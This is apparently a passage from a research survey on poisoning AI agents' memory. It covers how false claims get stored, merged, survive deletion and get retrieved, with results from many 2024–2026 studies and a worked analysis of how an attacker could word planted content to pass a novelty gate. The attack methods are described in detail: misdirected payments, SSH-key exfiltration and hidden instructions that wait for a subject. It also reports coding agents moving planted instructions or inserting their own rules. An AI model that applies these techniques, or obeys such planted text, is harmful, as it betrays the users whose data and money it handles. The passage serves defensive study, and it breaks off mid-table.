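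AdMem gives no utility score to plain facts, such as an account number. It stores them separately, and in the tests it placed all of them in the agent's context. A language model edits a stored fact when a new one refines or contradicts it. A false account number recorded as a fact would therefore have no score for misdirected payments to lower, and it would remain until later information led the model to correct it.

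### Merging and revision

A false claim can outlast its own entry by becoming part of another one. In A-MAC, this can happen as soon as the claim passes the gate. Suppose the store holds an accurate memory of a supplier's account number and usual delivery day. If a false notice about the account outscores that memory, Zhang and colleagues' merge step combines the two. The merged memory may then keep the correct delivery day but take the false account number.

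After the merge, an administrator has no separate false entry to delete. Deleting the merged memory would also erase the delivery day, and it wouldn't restore the true account number, which survives only if another memory or an outside record contains it.

D-MEM can spread a claim more widely. In the earlier example, an invented loyalty scheme scored high enough to trigger revision, so D-MEM would link it to older notes about the supplier and have a language model update them. The model might add the scheme to a note about the supplier's prices and another about last year's invoices. Deleting the original entry would leave both additions in place, among accurate details that the office had recorded long before the attack. Song and Xin designed revision to carry genuine changes through the memory, but they didn't measure its effect when the changes are false.

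AdMem merges two pieces of advice when it retrieves them together in more than 99% of the rounds in which it retrieves either. The merge can happen after 100 rounds. Even if all 100 uses of a false entry had failed, its utility would still be about 0.65, so merging could preserve its content long before decay removed it.

Merging can damage memories without any attacker. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly condensed their past experience into written lessons. Their performance improved briefly or levelled off, then declined, sometimes below that of the same agents without memory. One cause was that the models grouped experiences that had little in common. *MemForm* (2026) reports that consolidating the same experiences in a different order can change an agent's later behaviour. An administrator who finds a faulty memory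 therefore can't assume that someone planted it.

### Measurements over many sessions

Yang and colleagues measured how planted text spreads by inserting an instruction once, for example to transfer $10 to an attacker's account, and following it through later sessions. They distinguished the entries that first stored the instruction from copies that later appeared in other entries. The table shows how often at least one such copy was present in sessions where the system retrieved any of the planted content. The tuned wording is the version a language model refined through repeated trials on a separate set of tasks.

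| Memory system | Original wording | Tuned wording |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 40% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 18% | 37% |
| Letta | 23% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 22% | 46% |
| Memora | 38% | 52% |

Deleting the original entries just before these sessions would still have left a copy among the retrieved memories. A-MEM had the highest rate with both wordings. D-MEM takes its method of revising old notes from A-MEM but revises them less often. The experiment may understate the spread in some products, because Yang and colleagues kept retrieved memories out of the record that each session wrote back. Copies could arise only in other ways, such as when the agent followed the instruction and then stored an account of what it had done.

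The planted text usually lost influence over time. In runs of up to 60 sessions of mixed work, it affected a smaller share of tasks beyond the 30th session after planting than in the first ten for four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it affected about 15% of tasks throughout. Letta places a small core memory in the context window every time, so planted text that gets into that memory doesn't have to compete for retrieval. But when the store already held around 50 ordinary conversations, the planted instruction affected none of Letta's later tasks, perhaps because those conversations influenced what entered the core memory.

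*MemPoison* (2026) tested an attack that links a false claim to an invented name, so that later questions containing the name retrieve the claim. After planting it, the experimenters ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation with different kinds of memory maintenance. The success rate fell only slightly:

| Maintenance | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 96% | 92% |
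| Updating | 96% | 95% |
| Forgetting | 95% | 90% |

Over the same period, consolidation reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 93% to 81%. It therefore did more harm to accurate memories than to the planted one, which the attackers had worded to survive summarising. The attackers' questions also always contained the name, so the test provides little evidence about false claims that can only be retrieved through ordinary wording.

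Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *MemPoison*, varied the number of background records in the store from 50 to 500. Accuracy and the effect of the poison both fell as the number rose, but the rate of corrupted behaviour was still between 39% and 44% with 500 records. Both papers used memory systems that select for importance, so how long a claim lasts behind a novelty gate remains unmeasured.

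### Deleting false content from a text store

Finding every memory that depends on a sentence is harder than deleting the sentence itself from a text store. Language models write much of what these stores contain, often drawing on earlier memories. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes one run in which the model produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. A search for the false account number would miss a summary saying only that the supplier's payment details changed in March.

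Some systems also keep the same information in several forms. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) notes that an agent may hold the original messages, the extracted facts and a condensed note, so deleting one leaves the others. Nemori has this problem because it is designed to keep both extracted facts and full episodes. Deletion can even create a new copy, since version 2.2.1 of Mem0, according to *Forget the Lineage*, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. That copy is a privacy risk, but it can influence the agent only if something later reads it back.

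In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) put a made-up secret in an agent's memory, built a summary containing it and then deleted the original record. A single question still recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, while agents that had never received the secret never produced it. Removing or rebuilding every summary derived from the record reduced recovery to zero. The summaries in this test copied their sources word for word, which makes recovery easier than usual. An audit described in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) used summaries that kept only key facts and found a residue of 0.20 to 0.22 in the worst-affected part of memory.

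Correcting a memory leaves similar traces. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, compared six existing memory systems after a source had been deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a change in a tool. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected material remained available to the agent. Their own method reduces this to zero by withdrawing everything derived from the source before rebuilding any of it, but it works only with a complete record of which items were derived from which. It can also remove a lot of useful material. After deletions in one of the two benchmarks, the method could restore only 5.1% of the derived items it tried to rebuild.

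Ordinary users have less control than administrators. They can view and delete ChatGPT's saved memories, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that they must delete chats, files and data in connected apps separately.

*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) also warns that an agent may use its tools to fetch information again after someone has deleted it from its memory. A novelty gate could make this worse, although nobody seems to have tested it. While the false account is in the store, the gate treats another copy as redundant. Once an administrator deletes the stored copy, the same notice looks new again, and the assistant could store it the next time it visits the supplier's page.

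### Deleting false content from a network's weights

Memory held in weights has no entry to delete, so a designer has to make information fade or train the network to stop using it. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, tested standard methods for teaching a network new facts without losing old ones. The best method recalled 82% of facts that were still valid, but none answered "unknown" for any expired fact. Their own system answered "unknown" for 59% of expired facts and recalled 68% of valid ones.

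It does this by storing each fact in 2 of 32 columns of numbers, which shrink over time:

B ← B · exp(−Δt/τ)

B is a column's contents, Δt is the number of days since the last event, and τ is a lifespan that a small network sets when it stores the fact. The contents halve in about 17 days at the shortest setting, τ = 25, and in about 38 years at the longest, τ = 20,000. The network is meant to give stable facts long lifespans, and a false bank account number would look as stable as a true one. Facts also share columns, so a later fact can replace an earlier one's lifespan and accidentally make it last longer or shorter.

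Content about new subjects may last especially long in this kind of memory. *RPMem* (2026) describes a system that updates a fixed-size memory in a model's weights after each session. After one update, the memory retained 1.31 times as much of the contribution from sessions that introduced a new subject as from those that added to a known one. After 60 updates, it retained 6.64 times as much. The experiment measured traces in the memory, not correct answers, and included no false content, but the results suggest that an early false claim about a new subject could be hard to displace.

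Selecting memories by surprise doesn't solve how to remove them. In *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, Han (2026) tested whether EVAF would stop using outdated information. EVAF did so in 95 of 222 cases, compared with 91 for the unmodified model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier versions that trained the network to forget were unstable.

Research on image classifiers shows that removing poisoned training data can be hard even with a specialised method. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. Retraining from scratch is normally the most reliable remedy, but Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that it fails if the developer has identified only some of the poisoned data, because the new model learns the same behaviour from the rest. An agent's developer could instead restore a copy of the weights from before the attack, but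 this requires knowing when the false claim arrived and discards everything the agent has learned since.

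## Published attacks on the decision to store

Planted content can last only if an agent stores it. During 2026 several research groups measured how often agents store it, usually assuming the attacker controls only something the agent reads. The rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the memory system and the wording of the attack. None of the experiments varied how new the planted content was or how much weight the system gave to novelty, and only one included a gate that scores novelty. They show what gets past existing write policies, but not whether favouring novelty helps an attacker.

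### Four routes into memory

The broadest account of how agents come to store outside content is *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, from June 2026. It describes four routes, or write channels:

- The agent reads an explicit instruction to remember something and obeys it.
- A standing rule in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) tells the agent to save certain kinds of information, and the model judges whether each input qualifies.
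- The agent condenses the conversation into notes when the context window fills up or the session ends. Developers call this compaction.
- The agent turns a task it has finished into a written procedure, or skill, for later use.

The false notice on the supplier's page contains no instruction, so it would have to enter memory through the standing rule or through compaction. Skills come closest to a novelty rule, because an unfamiliar workflow can lead an agent to write a skill, as can recovering from an error, receiving a correction from the user or completing a task successfully. The study didn't compare unfamiliar workflows with familiar ones.

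It also lists nine weaknesses that make these routes exploitable. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or identify a statement's source. Two more are in the prompts. Write policies are often vague (OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, uses wording like "save important information"), and compaction prompts don't distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones.

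The other five are in the system's design. Nothing checks a memory between the decision to save it and the saving, and text from every source shares one context window. An outsider can trigger compaction by supplying a long text. Nobody inspects new skills, and an agent that revises its skills after each use may build on a planted step.

To measure the effect, the researchers built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases covering work such as email, web browsing and file handling. The attacker can alter material the agent reads but can't see the agent's memory and doesn't know which model it uses. The researchers tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how often each agent stored the planted content.

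| Planted content | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18% | 43% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 76% |
| Claim repeated across several inputs before compaction | 45% | 85% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 65% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 73% |
| Task that leads the agent to write a harmful skill | not applicable | 58% |
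| Average | 34% | 67% |

The plausible false fact is the closest match to the supplier notice, and the two agents differ most on it. Hermes has a more permissive rule than OpenClaw about what to save, and it condenses its notes once they reach 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memories at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads them only when it decides to run a search. Once stored, a false fact influenced a later session in 42% of cases on Hermes and 6% on OpenClaw. Multiplying these rates by the storage rates gives an overall success rate of about 27% for Hermes and 0.5% for OpenClaw.

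The study concludes that agents that write to and retrieve from memory more freely are easier to poison. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one model and two agents that differ in several ways. In the email, Slack and web tests, the researchers placed the planted text directly in the context window, labelled as outside data. Poisoning rates could differ when an agent fetches the material itself.

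The attack that worked best on Hermes relied on repetition, which compaction treats as a sign of importance. A novelty gate would instead treat repeated text as redundant, and it could be even more effective against an earlier attack called Zombie Agents. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much*, that attack needs an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop it.

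### Selection removes noise but keeps falsehoods

Several older attacks assume that an agent stores text exactly as it arrives. *MemPoison* tested attacks on memory systems that extract and rewrite the text first. The attacker sends the text to the agent in conversation, although the researchers argue that a web page or shared document could also carry it. They built assistants for personal, medical and financial questions and gave each 2,000 ordinary memories. They then tried several attacks on a plain document store and on three selective systems: A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem (the memory component of the LangChain toolkit).

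The document store kept everything. The table gives the range of results across the three assistants. In the columns for selective systems, the range also covers the three systems. *AgentPoison* and MINJA, the query-only attack by Dong and colleagues, are the older attacks.

| Planted text | Stored by selective systems | Succeeded against document store | Succeeded against selective systems |
|---|---|---|---|
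| Plain false statement | 87–100% | 0% | 0% |
| *AgentPoison* | 1–87% | 43–72% | 0–31% |
| MINJA | 17–98% | 6–45% | 1–26% |
| *MemPoison* | 91–100% | 92–99% | 77–95% |

*AgentPoison* attaches its harmful content to a trigger, an odd string of words used later to retrieve the memory. The selective systems often dropped the trigger as irrelevant, reworded it or saved it separately from the harmful content. MINJA depends on a long chain of reasoning, which extraction tended to shorten or break up. The systems nearly always kept the plain false statement, which had no trigger or reasoning chain and read like ordinary information.

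The plain statements never succeeded because every test question contained the trigger, which the statements lacked. This result therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary question about the same subject would have retrieved them.

The adapted attack gets past selection by making its trigger look like a name and tying it to the false claim in a single sentence, so that the system keeps the two together. The researchers also chose a name that would place the embedding of any text containing it far from those of ordinary memories, so that unrelated questions would not retrieve the planted memory. Novelty gates such as SAGE also measure distance from stored memories, so the same wording would probably earn a high novelty score. The experiment included no novelty gate, so this remains an inference.

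In another test on Hermes, the agent's own model decided what to save. The attacker presented a harmful medical recommendation as the user's personal preference. Four of the seven models stored it in every attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 88% and GPT-5.4 in 83%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stored it in only 20%. When Claude only answered questions and a separate system managed the memory, that system stored the planted content in 92% of attempts. The two tests used different agents, but a cautious model may offer little protection unless it controls what goes into memory.

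### Documents that plant memories about the user

Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only a document. The document leads the assistant to save an invented fact about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The researchers call this attack sleeper memory poisoning because the planted memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant.

The experiment used 700 pairs of documents and false memories. The documents included news articles, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should converse, and in the other 200 it was about actions the assistant should take. The researchers tested each model both when it saved its own memories and when a separate manager saved them. The table shows the share of attempts in which the system stored the false memory.

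| Model | Behaviour, model saves | Behaviour, manager saves | Actions, model saves | Actions, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

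Here the separate manager stored less in every case, the opposite of the Claude result in *MemPoison*. Neither arrangement is safer in general, because the result depends largely on which model does the saving and what the attacker's text looks like.

An attack's success depends heavily on its wording. Pulipaka and colleagues had one language model propose wordings and another criticise the failures, then kept the version that worked best on assistants not used in the search. A simpler attack put the false memory inside a fake user review. When models saved their own memories about behaviour, this attack succeeded in 79% of attempts on DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4.2% on GPT-5.5 and none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A low success rate for an untuned attack is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

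The search requires only feedback on whether a memory was saved. An attacker with a private copy of a system that favours novelty could run the same kind of search against the gate that decides what to store, but nobody appears to have tried this. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't vary novelty either.

The settings around a model also affected the results. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything under settings modelled on ChatGPT, but less under settings modelled on Claude or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still rejected most memories about actions under more permissive settings, perhaps because of its safety training.

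The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public web version of each of three assistants. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi K2.6 stored 22. These attacks had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the results confirm that the weakness exists in products but don't estimate how often attacks would succeed. This selection also explains why Claude did so much worse here than in the table.

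### Emails, calendar invites and a gate that scores novelty

The GhostWriter attack in *When Agents Remember Too Much* is the closest to the office assistant example. In one scenario, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

The researchers wrote 16 scenarios and ran each five times on five memory agents (A-MEM, Mem0, Letta, MemoryOS and ExpeL), each paired with four models. The attacker could send emails and calendar invites but couldn't access the memory or talk to the agent. The agents started with memories of a simulated working week.

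The storage rate was about 98%, partly because these agents automatically process each incoming message into a memory, so there is hardly any decision for an attacker to influence. After retrieval, the planted memories changed the agent's behaviour in about 60% of cases on average. The lowest rate was 28%, for ExpeL running Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL stores past attempts at tasks and treats them as examples rather than facts, which seems to make it less likely to act on a false memory.

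For comparison, the researchers sent the agents a standard prompt-injection text. The agents stored it about as often, but it changed later behaviour in at most 16.7% of cases, mainly because the agents rarely retrieved it.

The same study tested A-MAC, Zhang and colleagues' gate, which adds a novelty score to four others. This appears to be the only published attack on a gate that scores novelty. With its default settings, A-MAC admitted an average of 84% of the politely worded planted messages, which state false facts or make requests instead of giving orders. It admitted at least 54% of them in every combination of agent and model.

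A-MAC kept out the most messages when it ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash, because that model gave them low utility ratings. This fits the earlier calculations, in which utility was a bigger obstacle to false content than novelty. But the researchers didn't change the weight that A-MAC gives to novelty or report the novelty scores of the planted messages, so the effect of novelty is unknown. Running the attack again with that weight set to zero would show whether the novelty score had helped the attacker or held some messages back. Zhang and colleagues built A-MAC to select useful memories, not to stop attacks. (The study also proposes a security gate of its own.)

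### True statements that become false memories

An attacker can sometimes plant a false memory without writing anything false. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, studied social networks where AI agents share experiences. In their attack, one agent publishes a post quoting a conversation in which its user says they prefer a certain tool. When a second agent reads the post, its memory system records that the second agent's user prefers that tool.

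The post truthfully names its author, and the platform in the experiment attached the author's identity to every post, including when agents saved or retrieved it. The mistake arises because the quoted speaker appears only as "user", the word the reading agent's memory system normally uses for the person the agent works for.

Bu and colleagues examined the stored entries in three memory systems. Of the entries that contained the preference, 78% in Mem0, 76% in A-MEM and 99% in Hindsight attributed the preference to the victim's user and didn't mention the other agent. These percentages don't show how often reading a post led to an entry.

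When the researchers asked the systems to label whose preference each entry described, Mem0 named its own user 92.4% of the time and the other two did so every time. The systems had apparently misread the post, rather than just leaving out the source when writing the entry. The attack depended on the quoted conversation, and without it Mem0 credited the preference correctly in 95% of entries.

Across five memory systems and six models, agents chose the attacker's tool for an average of 92.4% of later requests. In a second version, the post also planted a preference for more accurate results, and the attacker presented the tool as needing private data to provide them. Agents chose the tool and gave it the data in an average of 69.6% of cases, ranging from 18% to 97% depending on the memory system and model.

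The misattribution explains most of this effect. In A-MEM and Hindsight, entries that credited the preference to the victim's user led the agent to the attacker's tool in 93% to 96% of cases, compared with 8% to 9% for entries that credited it correctly.

This is much like the source-monitoring errors people make, and checking the post for false statements would find nothing wrong. The experiment didn't vary novelty, but a novelty gate might readily admit such entries because a stranger's preference would often be new to the agent.

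### Coding agents that rarely overwrite their own files

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can keep memories in plain text files inside a project. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026) reported that in preliminary tests, outside content rarely made these two agents overwrite such files. The paper gives no success rate.

The researchers then planted instructions in the files themselves. One was to add code that prints the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The others were to install a software package with known security flaws and to recommend a particular credit card. The user then asked for ordinary help with code or personal finance. The table shows how often the agent followed each instruction in ten trials.

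| Model | Print the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Each instruction was in a different file, so differences between columns may partly reflect how much the agent trusted each file. With ten trials per cell, small differences between models mean little.

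Models that refused an instruction didn't always delete it. In ten runs of several consecutive sessions, Opus 4.7 always refused to print the key but never removed the instruction from the file. A less cautious model could follow it in a later session. GPT-5.2 rarely installed the package, but in one example it moved the instruction to a more trusted file. In other runs, GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 replaced the credit card rule with their own safety rule.

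A model could also become more likely to follow an instruction after following it once. Haiku 4.5 followed the key-printing instruction in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second sessions. By the second session, the project already contained similar code from the first, which seems to have made the instruction look normal.

Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, tested newer models on 36 programming tasks. Their memory files encouraged the agent to leave out security checks, presenting this either as good engineering practice or as a firm demand. Some agents identified the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. OpenCode, another coding agent, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning. These researchers also wrote the files themselves, so neither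 study measures a write gate or the effect of novelty.

### Why the storage rates differ so much

The studies gave attackers different kinds of access and tested different ways of saving memories.

| Work | Attacker controls | How content becomes a memory | Share stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | documents, pages and messages | the agent saves or condenses it | 34% and 67% on average |
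| *MemPoison*, main tests | one message to the agent | a memory system extracts and rewrites it | 91–100% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | one document | the model or a separate manager saves it | 5.5–99.8% |
| *When Agents Remember Too Much* | emails and calendar invites | the agent processes every message | about 98% |
| Bu and colleagues | posts on a social network | a memory system extracts preferences | no rate given |
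| Gadgil and colleagues | outside content | the coding agent edits a file | rarely, no rate given |

One likely reason the coding agents resisted is that changing a memory file is a deliberate edit. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the agents treat these files as more privileged than other material. The agents in the GhostWriter tests routinely turned incoming messages into memories, with no comparable step at which to object.

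The attacks also differed in effort. Gadgil and colleagues tried to get outside content into the files only in an initial exploration, and reported that such attacks "do not trivially succeed". Pulipaka and colleagues' fake review also rarely worked on the GPT and Claude models, but their tuned wording did far better. Similar tuning might also succeed against memory files.

A strict write policy doesn't seem to explain the difference. The test project's rules told the agent to save anything that might be useful later, even if the user had never expressed it as a preference. If the preliminary tests used the same rules, the agents resisted outside content despite a permissive policy.

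An agent that is hard to poison from outside can still follow a file that someone has already altered. Claude Code and Codex automatically load certain files as project instructions at the start of a session, and nothing in the text shows whether the user or an attacker wrote it.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best evidence of attempts on ordinary users comes from marketing instructions that Microsoft researchers found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. They collected the instructions from links in email traffic over 60 days. Every case involved a real business, and some of these businesses gave health or financial advice. In the most aggressive cases, businesses asked the assistant not only to trust them but also to remember a full product description.

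These links open the user's assistant with the text filled in, so the instruction arrives as though the user had typed it. A memory system that trusts its user more than outside content could therefore accept it. The method takes little skill, since free tools can add buttons with these links to a website. Promoters advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft demonstrated the method with a fictional website, which an assistant then listed as a trusted source. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported in its own Copilot. These are direct instructions to remember something, so their success wouldn't depend on a novelty rule.

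In June 2026, Microsoft described a slower attack, in which the assistant reads a shared document containing hidden instructions and does nothing unusual. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's content to memory. The scenario is hypothetical, but Microsoft based it on cases reported by the security researchers Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. The attack resembles the delayed commands in MPBench, which had the highest storage rate of any attack on OpenClaw. Microsoft says that Copilot now checks content before saving it.

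Other attacks bypass the agent's decision about what to store. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package altered the memory files that Claude Code keeps for all of a user's projects. The changes survived new sessions and restarts until Anthropic fixed the flaw. They also cite a report by the security company Snyk on a real campaign that used ClawHub, a site for sharing agent skills. Malicious skills there changed agents' memory files so that the attack would persist. A write gate cannot stop these attacks if other software can edit the files directly.

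## How planted memories are retrieved and acted on

A planted memory does harm only if the system retrieves it for a later request and the agent acts on it. The novelty that helps the memory get stored may also hinder its retrieval, because text that is unlike everything in the store may be unlike anything the user asks.

### Attacks on document collections

Researchers first studied retrieval corruption in document stores. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack on systems that answer questions from these stores. Each planted text must match a chosen question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and must also lead the model to the attacker's answer. On one standard set of questions, planting five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

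*AgentPoison* applied the idea to agents. The attacker searches for a trigger phrase that moves the embedding of any text containing it far from those of ordinary records and close to those of other texts with the phrase. Ordinary questions therefore rarely retrieve the planted records, while questions with the trigger usually do. The tests covered driving, question-answering and healthcare agents, with fewer than one record in a thousand poisoned. The system retrieved planted records in 82% of attempts, and 63% of attempts produced the result the attacker wanted.

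These results show that content can be far from everything else in a store and still be easy to retrieve. But the attack also requires the user's request to contain the trigger, and an intruder on a supplier's website can't control what an employee types.

### Harmful examples from ordinary queries

MINJA, the query-only attack by Dong and colleagues, works without a trigger in other users' questions. In the medical version, the attacker wants questions about one patient to return another patient's data. The attacker asks about the first patient and adds text that leads the agent to look up the second. The agent saves the question with its own reasoning, and later uses the saved entry as a worked example when someone asks a similar question.

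The text an attacker adds to a question makes the saved record harder to retrieve, because the system compares new questions with stored ones and real users don't write such text. The attacker therefore repeats the question with less of the added text each time, until the agent saves an ordinary question with the wrong reasoning attached. Across agents for web shopping, medical records and general questions, 98.2% of attempts planted a record and 76.8% of attacks changed the agent's reasoning on a victim's question.

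The attack succeeds much less often when the store already holds legitimate records. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack with 50 variants of the added text. They ran it first on an empty store and then on one with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. They also varied how many records the agent retrieved for each question. The table shows the success rates.

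| Store before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the attack failed mostly at retrieval. Planted content reached the model in every attempt on the empty store, but in only 27% of attempts when the store held legitimate records. The results for Llama are harder to interpret because the paper sometimes uses "injection success" to mean storing the content and sometimes to mean placing it in the context window.

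The bottom row suggests that correct records also help after retrieval. The attacker made four queries in that test, so the store probably held about ten records and the agent retrieved nearly all of them. The attack on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded less often than it did with the empty store, perhaps because the model also had correct examples to copy.

This experiment used only one pair of patients and two small, older models. It also measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another. Planted questions that name two patients rank low on this measure, and might rank higher with embeddings. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be even harder in a hospital with millions of records. Their expectation is reasonable for MINJA, but more recent attacks have succeeded against memory stores with many more records.

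### False records of past success

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) also exploits agents' tendency to copy earlier work. The attacker supplies a document, such as a software project's introductory file, containing records of tasks that supposedly went well. Some of these records recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a data check and marking it as passed. An agent that later faces a similar task may retrieve such a record and repeat the shortcut.

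The test store held 100 sound records and 10 harmful ones. Across 12 ordinary data-analysis requests, the agent retrieved a total of 48 records, 23 of them harmful. Harmful records therefore made up 9% of the store but 48% of the records retrieved. The agent searched by keywords and by embeddings and kept the results of both, so a harmful record had to match only one search.

Srivastava and He conclude that agents adopt the shortcuts, but the only result they report is about retrieval. They also wrote the records and the 12 requests themselves, so the share could differ for requests from real users. The attack doesn't test a write gate, because they assume that the agent runs code in the document, and that code builds the poisoned store directly.

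### False memories that resemble true ones

The whole attack in *ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is based on embedding similarity, which the target systems use to rank memories. In one version, the attacker has seen earlier conversations and plants altered copies of their content. In the other, the attacker knows a question the user will ask and plants a memory that restates it with a false answer. The tests used A-MEM and Mem0.

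When Mem0 retrieved ten memories per question, at least one was planted for 98% to 99.8% of questions, depending on the wording. Planting one false answer per question lowered the F1 score (here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) by 40% to 52% across three models, and planting two lowered it by 47% to 62%. An adapted version of *PoisonedRAG*, an attack on document stores, lowered it by only 4% to 13%, so success against a document store doesn't carry over easily to agent memory.

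Planted text can do harm even if it contains nothing false. Garbled, misspelled copies of true memories lowered Mem0's score by 44% and A-MEM's by 9%, probably because they displaced useful memories.

A novelty gate should stop many of these attacks. Piehl and colleagues require each planted memory to be close to a stored memory or to a target question. A gate like SAGE's would tend to ignore a close copy of a stored memory. But the novelty of a memory written to match a question depends on whether the store already covers the subject. Piehl and colleagues say the attack also works when no correct memory exists, although they tested it on questions that the stored conversations could answer.

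### When content can be both new and easy to retrieve

A novelty gate favours content that differs from stored memories, while retrieval favours memories similar to a future request. These criteria conflict when the request is about something the agent already remembers, but not when the user asks about a subject for the first time.

For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the office assistant's store holds one memory, the supplier's true bank account, at (1, 0). The intruder could plant a false account number at (3, 1), or a false procedure at (1, 3) for claiming refunds, which the office has never discussed. Later, an employee asks the assistant either to pay an invoice, a request embedded at (2, 1), or to claim a refund, a request embedded at (1, 2).

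| Memory | Novelty when it arrives | Similarity to the payment request | Similarity to the refund request |
|---|---|---|---|
| True account, already stored | – | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| False account | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| False refund procedure | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

The false account would be easy to retrieve for a payment, but its novelty is 0.05, so a distance-based gate would probably reject it. The false refund procedure has high novelty and is also the best match for the refund request. If the store had already held the true refund procedure at (1, 4), the false one's novelty would have been only 0.003.

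The same reasoning gives a general limit. The angle between a stored memory and a planted claim can't be larger than the angle from the memory to the request plus the angle from the request to the claim. Suppose the gate demands a novelty of at least 0.5, which means an angle of at least 60° from every stored memory, and the attacker wants a similarity of at least 0.9 to the request, which means an angle of at most 26°. The request must then be at least

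60° − 26° = 34°

from every stored memory, which corresponds to a similarity of at most 0.83. The refund request meets this condition, with a similarity of 0.45 to the only stored memory. The payment request, at 0.89, does not, so no wording could satisfy both rules for it.

The attacker may not need a similarity as high as 0.9, because most systems retrieve whichever memories rank highest. If the store holds nothing else about refunds, even a loosely related claim could rank near the top. A gap in the store would therefore help the attacker both by making the claim look new and by leaving few memories to outrank it.

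The drawback of choosing such a subject is that the false memory may go unused for a long time. Employees pay invoices every month but may not claim a refund for years, and a false memory about refunds has no effect until they do. The attacker has to guess which new subject the user will eventually ask about. Good candidates might be a new supplier, newly installed software or an approaching tax deadline.

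All of this is inferred from the formulas. No published study appears to have planted content in a memory store with a novelty gate and measured retrieval for subjects the store did and didn't cover. The effect would be smaller with embedding models that give even unrelated texts a similarity of 0.7, because few texts would then look very new.

Some systems avoid the conflict by supplying memories that don't resemble the request. Letta does this with its core memory, and other assistants load their whole list of saved facts. Memora, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues tested, also follows links between memories. In one case, a harmless fact matched the request, and Memora also retrieved the earlier session it came from, which contained the planted instruction. In systems like these, a claim could be unusual enough to pass the novelty gate and still reach the model.

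### An instruction that waits for a subject

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests the Trojan Hippo attack on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email, and the assistant stores an instruction from it while reading the inbox. The instruction takes effect only when the user later discusses money, health, law, tax or identity documents, as most people eventually do. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

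After planting the instruction, the experimenters ran up to 100 ordinary sessions before the user raised the sensitive subject. They counted an attack as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker. An automated search had tuned each email on separate practice cases. These are the success rates after 100 sessions:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
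|---|---|---|
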